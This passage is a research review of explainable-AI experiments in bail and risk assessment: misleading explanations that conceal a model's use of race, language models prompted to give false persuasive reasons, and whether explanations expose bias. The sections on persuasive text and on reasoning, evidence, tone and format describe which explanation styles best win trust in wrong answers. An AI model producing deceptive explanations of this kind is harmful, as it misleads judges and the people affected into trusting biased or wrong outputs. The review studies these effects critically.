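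The students read that state-of-the-art machine learning had generated an explanation of a black-box model designed to help judges make bail decisions. They answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and gave their reasons in writing. Students who saw the model apparently got the same wording, so they may have thought they were reading a perfectly faithful explanation rather than the model itself.

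The four versions cover every combination of showing or omitting the two pairs of features. The table gives the share of students who said yes.

| | Past jail time and missed hearings omitted | Past jail time and missed hearings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender shown | 9.1% (the model itself) | 10% (fidelity 98.9%) |
| Race and gender omitted | 70% (fidelity 97.3%) | 88% (fidelity 98.2%) |

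Fidelity doesn't explain the results, since the most faithful of the three explanations persuaded 10% of its readers and the least faithful persuaded 70%. The large difference came from whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. Adding acceptable features to a list that included them persuaded almost nobody. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the participants' written reasons also supported this interpretation, but they published no quotations or counts.

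The results fit only part of the rule the researchers had used to predict which explanations people would accept. Under that rule, readers should have rejected the explanation with neither pair of features because it lacked the desired ones, but 70% accepted it. These students seem to have looked for features that should not be there and worried less about missing ones.

Each version was a single text, and the researchers published only the model and the explanation that persuaded 88% of its readers. The other two explanations may have differed in ways unrelated to the four features, such as including a rule that struck readers as silly. The model's own rules are also offensive in a specific way, because they assess Black people by whether they pay rent. A student might have rejected that but tolerated a milder use of race.

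### What ten students per group can establish

Lakkaraju and Bastani published no group sizes, significance tests or margins of error. The calculations below are not theirs and use group sizes inferred from the percentages. The 9.1% is probably 1 student out of 11, and the 10% and 70% are probably 1 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. The 88% is probably 8 out of 9, because the researchers also write that the explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely, and 8/9 divided by 1/11 is 9.8. These groups add up to 40 students, but 41 took part. No four groups that add up to 41 reproduce all the percentages, so one student may not have answered.

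Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, measures how easily chance could produce a difference. Nine students saw the most trusted explanation and 11 saw the model, and nine of these 20 students said yes. If the two texts had the same effect, those nine could have been any nine of the 20, which gives 167,960 possible combinations. In 99 of these, eight of the nine come from the explanation group, as happened in the study. In one, all nine do, and in 55, none does. Every other split is more likely than the one that occurred, so the probability is 155 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.0009.

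| Comparison | Students who said yes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender omitted, desired features shown, against the model | 8 of 9, 1 of 11 | 0.0009 |
| All four features omitted, against the model | 7 of 10, 1 of 11 | 0.008 |
| All four features omitted, against all four shown | 7 of 10, 1 of 10 | 0.02 |
| Race and gender omitted, with desired features against without | 8 of 9, 7 of 10 | 0.58 |

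The main result holds even if the guessed group sizes are slightly wrong. If the 88% was 7 students out of 8, p is still about 0.001. If the missing student saw the most trusted explanation and said no, p rises only to 0.002. The contrast is starker when the groups are combined. Of the 21 students who could see race and gender, 2 said yes, compared with 15 of the 19 who could not. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 70,000 times, although the groups were combined this way after the results were known.

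The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to almost 100% for the most trusted explanation and 0.2% to 41% for the model. The ratio of 9.8 is especially fragile because only one of the 11 students who saw the model said yes. If two had, the ratio would have been 4.9.

Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute the rise from 70% to 88% to the desired features. Their data give little support for this, because with groups of 9 and 10, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance more than half the time. The desired features may well help, but a study would need roughly 70 to 80 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

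### Letting students question the model

The six students who were not in the main experiment used MUSE to request customized explanations. A user names the features of interest, and the program uses only those features in its outer conditions. For example, a doctor examining a model that predicts depression could name exercise and smoking to see how the model makes predictions for patients with different habits. A student who named race and gender would get separate rules for Black men, white women and so on.

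One of the six (16.7%) trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that this is much closer to the 9.1% who trusted it after seeing its rules than to the rates for the misleading explanations, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.01 when this result is compared with the explanation that persuaded 8 of 9 students, but 0.12 when it is compared with the one that persuaded 7 of 10. The researchers do not describe how they chose the six or what the six asked. All six had taken part in the survey about which features to leave out, so they had good reason to ask about race.

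The remedy also works only if the operator allows the question. The program that produced the misleading explanations had been altered to exclude race and gender from its candidate conditions, so it could not have answered a query about race. A county that relied on the vendor's own software could choose its explanation freely and still get a misleading one. Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest explanations based on what causes a model's outputs, but they did not test any.

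### From law students to courts

Law students can be poor stand-ins for judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same experimental case to 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools. They varied the law and how sympathetic the case was. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the reverse. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we can plausibly learn about courts only from fairly realistic experiments, above all those with real judges.

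Their warning is mainly about legal reasoning, and approving a risk assessment tool is a different task. Nobody knows whether the people who choose tools read a list of rules more like students or more like judges. Judges may respond to explanations in ways that results from students would not predict. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed eight sitting judges explanations of PSA recommendations. The judges first misread the explanations and then ignored them.

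The students also judged no individual defendants. They answered one hypothetical question about a tool, so the study measured their trust in it but not their reliance on it. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat the bail study as an example of manipulating explanations by hand. In their own experiments, people made decisions about individual cases, including whether someone would reoffend, and automatically altered explanations made those decisions less fair.

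A more serious gap is the lack of a group that received no explanation, which leaves two ways to interpret the 70% and 88%. The explanations may have raised students' trust, or most students may have been willing to deploy any tool described as state-of-the-art until they learned something bad about it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) gives some support to the second interpretation, because its lay participants mostly agreed with a discriminatory model even when they had almost no information about it. Under either interpretation, the students approved a model that they would probably have rejected after seeing its rules. But if trust was high to begin with, a vendor could get such a model approved without a clever explanation, simply by not mentioning race.

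The first-phase survey may also have affected the answers, because it asked these same students which features to omit. That could have made them quicker to object when race appeared and more comfortable when it did not. The researchers do not report how much time passed between the two phases. A vendor without such a survey would have to guess which features readers object to, though race and gender are easy guesses.

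Most of these objections don't undermine the main comparison, because participants were randomly assigned to groups. Every group consisted of law students who had taken the survey and answered the same question, so those facts can't explain why the groups differed. The experiment still shows that a list of rules without race and gender led legally trained readers to approve a model that similar readers rejected when they saw its actual rules. It didn't measure how large this effect would be among people who buy or use risk assessment tools.

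### Would informed people always reject the model?

The definition of a misleading explanation depends on what people decide when they know the facts. The students who saw the model knew its rules, but the published account does not mention that they were told how accurate it was or how many Black and white defendants it would keep in jail. They may have rejected the model because they objected to the use of race itself, or because they guessed that Black defendants would suffer from it.

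These are different objections, and Nyarko, Goel and Sommers found a way to separate them in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. In July 2020 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 American adults about pretrial risk assessment tools. Among those given no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignores race to one that considers it, and 65% preferred a tool that ignores gender. The figure for race makes it less likely that the law students objected only because of the earlier survey.

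Other respondents first read a short argument that a tool that ignores race would overstate the risk Black defendants pose. According to this argument, police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three past arrests are weaker evidence of danger when the defendant is Black. These respondents showed, on average, no statistically detectable preference for the tool that ignores race. The argument had a similar effect on 249 practising lawyers. Another 613 people saw hypothetical release figures. Their support for the tool that considers race or gender rose with the share of Black or female defendants it would release.

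More information might therefore have changed the law students' verdict in either direction. The bail model did not use race to correct for unequal policing. It labelled Black men who paid no rent as risky without using their records, and a student who learned how many people this affected might have objected more strongly. But if a model did make the correction that Nyarko and colleagues described, an explanation that merely listed race among its features could lead readers to reject a tool they would have accepted had they known why it used race. That explanation would also be misleading, even though it would disclose more than the one that 88% of the students trusted.

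### Related experiments since 2020

No one appears to have published a direct replication with the same model and explanations. The closest later test is *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which found that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy for that feature. This matters for courts because the PSA, for example, has neither race nor gender among its nine factors. The law students rejected a model whose rules contained the words "African American", but they might have accepted one that used a postcode instead, even if the researchers had shown them the model itself.

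## Experiments with irrelevant, false and persuasive explanations

The law students in the bail study read explanations that left something out. Other researchers have added true but useless detail, given reasons unconnected to the model, falsified the weights of the model's inputs, or had a language model argue for a wrong answer. Most of their participants were members of the public recruited online, and only one of the tasks, predicting reoffending, resembles a bail judge's. In most experiments that compared an output with and without such an explanation, people trusted or followed the output more when it was explained. The effects were mostly modest, and one small study found no increase in how much people followed the output.

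### True but irrelevant detail

Correll and colleagues built a model whose only rule was to predict that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates, along with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group of 28 was told little more than that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A second group of 27 also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The other 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and short profiles of three similar candidates.

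Everything on the screen was true, but the researchers had chosen it carefully. They showed the three similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions. The model predicted that all the Black men in the records would fail, but most had passed, so the real results helped to hide what the model was doing.

People who saw the most detail agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, against 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, against 75.3%. Their average score on a trust questionnaire was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. The second group also had the accuracy figures, so those alone did not produce the rise in agreement. It could have come from the charts, the similar candidates or the amount of material, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

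Both groups given extra information rated the model as fairer across races than the first group did (4.8 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Three of the 83 participants identified part of the rule, and nobody identified all of it.

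The model was 93.7% accurate, but 94.8% of all candidates passed, so a rule that passes everyone would be 94.8% accurate. The model differs from that rule only in predicting that every Black man fails. This gains one correct prediction for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. The model was right about 937 of every 1,000 candidates and the rule about 948, so the Black men who passed outnumbered those who failed by 11 per 1,000 candidates. Predicting that Black men would fail therefore made the model less accurate as well as discriminatory. Participants could not work this out because nobody told them the overall pass rate.

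### Explanations with no connection to the model

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, went further and explained a system that guessed at random. The researchers picked cases so that it was right exactly half the time. Their 162 participants each made eight predictions on two of three subjects: whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day in a place in Australia, and whether water was safe to drink. They answered first, then saw the system's prediction and decided whether to change their answer.

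In half of the experiment, predictions came without explanations. In the other half, a program searched real records for something that would make the random prediction look reasonable. One explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values for "the most influential features" also had a low risk of stroke. The percentage came from real records, but the system had not used any features to make its prediction.

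When the system disagreed with them, people were more likely to switch to its answer if it came with an explanation (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). That odds ratio would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 69%, but the interval is compatible with almost no effect. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers (odds ratio 2.06) and more likely to agree that they trusted the system (odds ratio 2.68).

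In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used a similar design but got a different result. Eighty people listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. For 40 of them, each prediction came with a paragraph by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction.

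Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not see them, but the difference is not statistically significant. In both groups, people switched in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations, but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about because it had only the lyrics, title, artist and country. None of the participants remarked on this.

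Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations matter most when people cannot check the output themselves, which would account for much of the difference. The Eurovision participants could hear the music, and they judged 63% to 70% of the songs correctly before seeing any AI prediction. They had good reason to trust their own judgement over that of a system that had no access to the music, whereas few people have comparable instincts about the concentration of solids in drinking water.

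Spillner and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the AI's predictions may have made people less willing to change their answers. This alone cannot explain the difference, because participants in the other study also answered first. Chance may have contributed. The Eurovision group with explanations did better before seeing the AI's predictions, and it included three people who knew several of the songs, one of whom knew all the winners. A rough calculation from the 7 and 10 switchers gives an odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.9. The two studies counted switches differently, but their intervals overlap, so they do not clearly contradict each other.

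Bail is closer to the stroke and water tasks, because a judge setting bail cannot check whether the defendant will miss a hearing in three months. But like the Eurovision listeners, a judge may know things that the tool does not, such as that the defendant has just found a job.

### False reasons for real and altered labels

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested explanations of labels that the model had not given. Their model classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported its label. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the reversed label. They recruited 200 people, excluded those who answered too fast or always gave the same answer, and analysed 3,500 ratings from the remaining 140.

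Participants rated their agreement that the classification was correct on a five-point scale, averaging 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, given that the real labels were right about 87% of the time. The explanations may have made the reversed labels credible, or people may have paid too little attention to notice the problem. Without a group that saw labels alone, the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

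The researchers then trained programs to detect deceptive explanations, using labelled examples of honest and deceptive ones. The programs were more than 90% accurate when the manipulation was strong, but rarely more than 60% accurate when it was slight, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneider and colleagues also proved that the omission of a feature can be detected if two records differ only in that feature and receive different labels, as the Black and white versions of Daniel did when charged with a felony. Real files seldom contain two defendants who differ only in race, which is one reason to give auditors access to the model, as the researchers recommend.

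Li and Yin's experiment came closest to a court's task. Participants saw a defendant's age, race, gender, criminal history and current charge, along with a prediction from a model that was right 62% of the time, and decided whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant made 15 such decisions. For 160 participants, the standard programs SHAP and LIME showed how much each feature had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Another 92 saw false contributions, which the researchers had chosen to push participants towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

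Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, but false alarms (predictions of reoffending that did not come true) became significantly more unequal between Black and white defendants among people who saw the false contributions. These people rated the explanations just as transparent and useful as the others did, and trusted the model about as much. A court that surveyed its judges about the explanations would therefore not have detected the increase in inequality.

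The same technique could also improve decisions. When the researchers instead chose false contributions that favoured the answer most likely to be right, another 84 people became significantly more accurate at predicting reoffending, and they did not notice anything unusual either.

### Persuasive text from language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any conclusion, right or wrong. The bail tools described earlier print factors and scores, not prose, so the experiments with generated explanations concern a product that courts might buy later.

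A team led from the MIT Media Lab compared the effect of an AI's verdict alone with that of a verdict plus a reason (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*). The researchers asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each headline was true, and it was wrong about half the time. It gave 289 people only the verdict and gave the other 300 a reason as well, written by the language model GPT-3. Everyone could then revise their rating.

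An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), reports the effect sizes. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. False reasons added another 0.32 and 0.72 points, increasing each effect by a little over two-fifths, so the verdicts caused most of the damage.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it does not establish that false reasons are inherently more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a false one.

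In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written to be more or less persuasive. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations supported the model's actual predictions, so they were not deceptive.

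People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with mild persuasion was not statistically significant, and reliance tapered off with extreme persuasion. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests this was because people who saw explanations followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

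In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answers and explanations. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, but did not answer the questions themselves. Ten of the AI's answers were right and 30 were wrong. Average trust was 4.75 for the right answers and 4.38 for the wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues describe trust in right and wrong answers as nearly identical, but this applies only to the roughly 65% of ratings that participants attributed mainly to the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When participants relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

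Whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones depended heavily on the subject. In biology and medicine, they trusted wrong answers more, with an average rating of 5.10 against 4.76 for right answers, and they also trusted wrong answers more in business. In social science and law, they trusted right answers more, at 5.04 against 3.92. These averages cannot isolate the effect of the wording, because the AI's persuasive explanations of wrong answers differed from its explanations of right ones both in how they were argued and in whether they were correct.

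### Reasoning, evidence, tone and format

Fan and colleagues instructed the language model to vary its explanations in four respects:

- **Evidence.** Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject. Equations and proofs did about as well in mathematics and logic.
- **Tone.** A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or expressions of sympathy, especially in technical subjects.
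- **Reasoning.** Analogies and lists of deciding factors helped in business, politics, law and mathematics. The type of reasoning made little difference in medicine and the natural sciences.
- **Format.** Visual emphasis, such as tables or highlighting, clearly helped only in mathematics and logic.

The most effective combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, for which trust in wrong answers was 0.91 points higher than trust in right ones. For the least effective, which paired an analogy with equations, it was 3.51 points lower. These rankings are unstable because the options allow 126 combinations, with an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers each. The highest and lowest results therefore depend partly on chance and on which questions those combinations were used for.

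Marusich and colleagues also found that extreme persuasion did not increase reliance, which makes the preference for sober writing more credible. A misleading explanation of a risk score would probably work better if it were written like an official report than like an advertisement.

Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones. They classified an explanation as valid if its conclusion would follow from its premises, whether or not the premises were true. "This company is bankrupt, because it has a new chief executive" would be invalid. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid, while the difference for true headlines was not significant. Readers could apparently notice some reasons that did not support the verdict. This would not help them with the most trusted explanation in the bail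 study, because its rules are coherent and lead to the right label for almost every defendant.

### Who was more susceptible

Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, people with less education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. The evidence is clearest for age. Participants aged 65 or over rated wrong answers 3.92 on average and right ones 4.94. The two youngest groups rated wrong answers higher, with averages of 4.49 and 4.42.

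The differences by education are much smaller than the conclusion suggests. People with master's degrees rated wrong answers 4.38 and people with doctorates rated them 4.31, while people with less education rated them between 4.37 and 4.53. Those who trusted AI most at the outset rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.6, but rated right answers 5.78. They were more trusting in general, yet they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people with doctorates did.

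In the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, people who were sure of their first answer rarely switched, doing so about 10% of the time without an explanation and 14% with one. Those with no confidence switched 71% and 87% of the time, respectively. The difference in the explanation's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant.

In the headline study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after a false explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible cause. Participants who scored high on a short test of the ability to resist a tempting first answer were not significantly less influenced by the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. Knowledge probably helps when people actually know the answer rather than merely feel well informed, as when Fan's participants relied on what they had learned.

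### Trust and reliance across the experiments

The table separates what people said about the system from what they did with its output. A dash means the published results include no comparison of the groups on that point.

| Study | Manipulation | Compared with | Stated trust | Decisions or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | True but irrelevant detail | Less detail | Higher | Agreement up 13 points |
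| Sadeghi and colleagues | Reasons for random predictions | Prediction alone | Higher | More switching to the system's answer |
| Spillner and colleagues | Reasons based on random lyrics | Prediction alone | Slightly higher, few replies | No clear difference |
| Schneider and colleagues | Reversed label with supporting words | Real label and explanation | – | Agreement slightly lower |
| Li and Yin | False contributions of features | Standard explanations | No clear difference | More unequal false alarms |
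| Danry and colleagues | False reasons for wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts alone | – | Beliefs less accurate |
| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive but honest text | Prediction alone | – | More reliance, except with extreme persuasion |
| Fan and colleagues | Persuasive text for wrong answers | Explained right answers | Slightly lower | – |

Trust and behaviour did not always change together. Li and Yin changed people's decisions without changing their opinion of the system, and the Eurovision explanations may have improved opinions without changing decisions.

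The comparison groups also limit what the studies can establish. Four studies included people who saw an output with no explanation, and in three of these, adding an explanation increased the output's influence. This supports the view that explanations can raise trust, a question the bail study left open. But none of the four tested an explanation that concealed the use of race.

### What carries over to a judge

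None of these experiments had judges as participants. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, identifies substantial gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice. Testing a language model in place of judges would not fill those gaps, because when *Judge AI* (2026) repeated Spamann and Klöhn's experiments with one, the model followed the law more strictly than the judges had and closely resembled the students.

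Judges' expertise in law and procedure might help them notice when a reason does not support its conclusion. It helps them less with statistical claims, such as an accuracy figure quoted without the trivial rule's result for comparison. Participants in Fan's study had low trust in wrong answers about law, but they were a general sample, so this may reflect the questions more than any legal skill. Judges may also disregard explanations, as those in the study by Yacoby and colleagues did, which would make them hard to mislead with an explanation.

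Participants risked at most a small bonus, and those in the stroke and water study entered a draw for gift cards. Judges have to answer for a release that goes wrong. That accountability might make them examine a score more closely, or it might make them favor a neutral report full of statistics because they could cite it afterwards to defend their decision.

Participants also made only 8 to 40 judgements, usually in one session, while a judge may use the same tool for years. In Fan's study, trust fell by only about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole session. Trust was far lower after a participant had distrusted several answers in a row, but suspicious people have more such runs, so experience may not have caused the difference. Marusich's participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made them rely on the model more.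 Judges get slower and poorer feedback. They may hear if someone they released misses court, but they cannot learn whether someone they detained would have appeared.

In court, a defence lawyer can challenge an explanation before the judge acts on it, but none of the experiments included such a challenge. The findings on logic suggest that one could help when the reasoning is poor, since even unaided readers gave less credence to some invalid explanations. To challenge a coherent explanation that omits race, a lawyer would need something like Schneider's matching pair, which they could not find with only one client's file.

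## Whether explanations help people notice a biased risk model

Researchers who favour explanations argue that a person who can see why a model rated someone risky can also see when the reason is unfair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) wrote that explanations enable people to "identify and address fairness and other issues". The bail study gives this view some support, because only 10% of the law students who read an explanation that mentioned race and gender trusted the model. In other experiments, too, many people objected when an explanation named a protected feature. They were much less likely to recognise a proxy for one, and recognising bias seldom helped them make better decisions about individuals.

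### When the explanation names race

In September 2018, Dodge and colleagues asked 160 American crowdworkers to assess a model that would supposedly help judges make bail decisions. They had trained it on ProPublica's COMPAS data, using race, age, severity of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile record. Being Black raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19%. In a second version, trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce this bias, being Black lowered the predicted odds by about 4%. Both versions were right about two-thirds of the time.

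Each participant read about six defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. They then saw the model's prediction with an explanation and rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made it. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

| Style | Scope | What the participant read |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | The weight of every feature, as a row of plus or minus signs |
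| Demographic | Global | For each category, such as an age band, the share of past defendants who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | The changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | Local | The share of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome |

For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four, and the difference was larger with the local explanations. The sensitivity style was the most direct, with one example stating that a man called Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

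Participants' reactions to the bias depended on their existing views about using race. About a third thought it was fair to use race or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased version of the model as less fair than the corrected one. The evidence that sensitivity explanations worked best on the biased version is tentative, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers added these prior views to the analysis (p = 0.03, compared with 0.66 before). The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it compares the styles only with each other and does not show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

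Revealing cases would make up a much smaller share of what a court sees than of what these participants saw. The test data contained 23 defendants whose prediction depended on race and 992 whose prediction did not, or about one revealing case in 44. The researchers deliberately made revealing cases a third of those each participant saw. An official who read sensitivity explanations for 20 defendants chosen at random would have a 63% chance of seeing none in which the prediction depended on race. The influence style shows the weight on race every time, but it doesn't identify the defendants whose predictions depend on it.

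People learn much less from seeing the defendants' race than from seeing that the model used it. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal records. A model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal records called the different labels fair 54.0% of the time. Those who also saw race called them fair 55.9% of the time, a difference that chance could easily produce.

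Only 6% of these participants thought that a model should use race, so indifference is unlikely to explain the result. In 10 of the 14 pairs, the two defendants differed in race, sex and age, but a reader could not tell whether any of these differences had affected the labels. In 11 of the 13 written reasons that mentioned race, participants set it aside and called the labels unfair on other grounds.

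### When the model uses a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* compared a model that used a protected feature, gender, with one that instead used the applicant's college, where having attended a women's college acted as a proxy for gender. The 350 participants, all members of the public, predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers used real loan records but invented each applicant's gender, making women less likely than men to have repaid on time. Participants saw ten applicants at a time, and the model predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men.

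Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to it. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about two-thirds of the rate for men, below the 80% that American discrimination rules use as a warning sign. Some of the people who had seen applicants' colleges also received a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

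The table shows how each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness (on a five-point scale) and the fairness of their own decisions. The second measure is the share of women a participant accepted divided by the share of men, so a fall means less equal treatment.

| What changed | Rating of the model's fairness | Women's acceptance rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| Gender model: explanation added | −0.89 | −0.13 |
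| College model: explanation added | No clear change | −0.10 |
| College model, no explanation: bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.42 | No clear change |
| College model, with explanation: bias disclosed | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| College model, with explanation: bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| College model: explanation and both disclosures, compared with none of them | −0.46 | No clear change |

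Explanations helped people recognise that the gender model was unfair, but they still accepted 13 percentage points fewer women than people who saw no explanations. With the college model, people did not recognise the bias and accepted 7 points fewer women. Participants' written reasons suggest that the explanations led them to adopt the model's view of colleges. Some people who saw no explanations judged colleges by their own idea of prestige, while one who saw explanations wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

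Disclosing the link between colleges and gender made decisions fairer among people who had received explanations. However, their decisions were still no fairer to women than those of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures. The improvement therefore mostly reversed harm that the explanations had caused. Practice may also have contributed, because the disclosures always came between the first and second sets of applicants. But people without explanations had the same practice, and their decisions did not become clearly fairer.

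Explanations also raised participants' accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but this is weak evidence that explanations help. The researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the model's bias counted as accurate.

Disclosure failed with some participants for reasons that could also arise in court. Some could not remember which colleges were for women, which suggests that a list linking postcodes to race would need to appear beside each risk score rather than in a training session. Others deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who generally trusted AI more were also less likely to recognise the college model as unfair.

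### Objecting to a model without spotting its mistakes

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examined why recognising bias might not lead to better decisions. Participants read short biographies, saw a model's recommendation for each, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. The researchers had trained two models, one on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job. Both gave the same recommendations on the biographies in the experiment, including mistakes that followed stereotypes, such as classifying a female professor as a teacher. One group of participants saw the first model's most predictive words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting.

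People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model as less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They labelled more women as professors whether or not the women were professors, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women without making decisions more accurate. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

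Errors can become more equal across racial groups without becoming fewer. Suppose a model rates 100 Black defendants as risky and is wrong about 50. A judge learns that the model uses race and overrules 20 of the ratings, but cannot tell which are wrong. On average, the judge corrects 10 wrong ratings and overturns 10 right ones. False alarms among Black defendants fall from 50 to 40, which may bring them closer to the figure for white defendants, but the total number of mistakes stays at 50.

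Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one would consider this an improvement. But the explanation would have contributed little to it, because the judge could have achieved the same result by overruling ratings of Black defendants at random. The judge also would not have overruled any ratings if a similar model had reached the same ones using features that looked relevant.

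Studies that test explanations on models with ordinary errors, rather than deliberate bias, give similarly modest results. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four styles of explanation with no explanation. In the study, 782 people predicted reoffending and 561 predicted which trees grow in an area. Each person made 32 predictions, before and after seeing the model's. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it more when it deserves trust.

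Results differed greatly between the two tasks. For predicting reoffending, which people felt they knew more about, *Are Explanations Helpful?* found that showing each feature's contribution met more of these goals than the other styles did. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change to reverse a prediction, did not seem to improve the match between trust and accuracy. Yet the sensitivity explanations that best exposed the use of race in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues are of this same kind, so a style that reveals a forbidden reason well can still be poor at helping people decide when to follow the model. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but that explanations did not significantly improve this ability.

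An explanation of the model also cannot reveal bias in the person reading it. If a judge raises scores for Black defendants and lowers them for white ones, a faithful account of the model's features will not show this. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 people to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Their model did not use race or gender, but participants saw both in each defendant's profile, as a judge would. Different explanations improved people's assessment of the model's accuracy, fairness or calibration, but none improved the combined accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's own estimates.

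### A parole experiment with random bias charts

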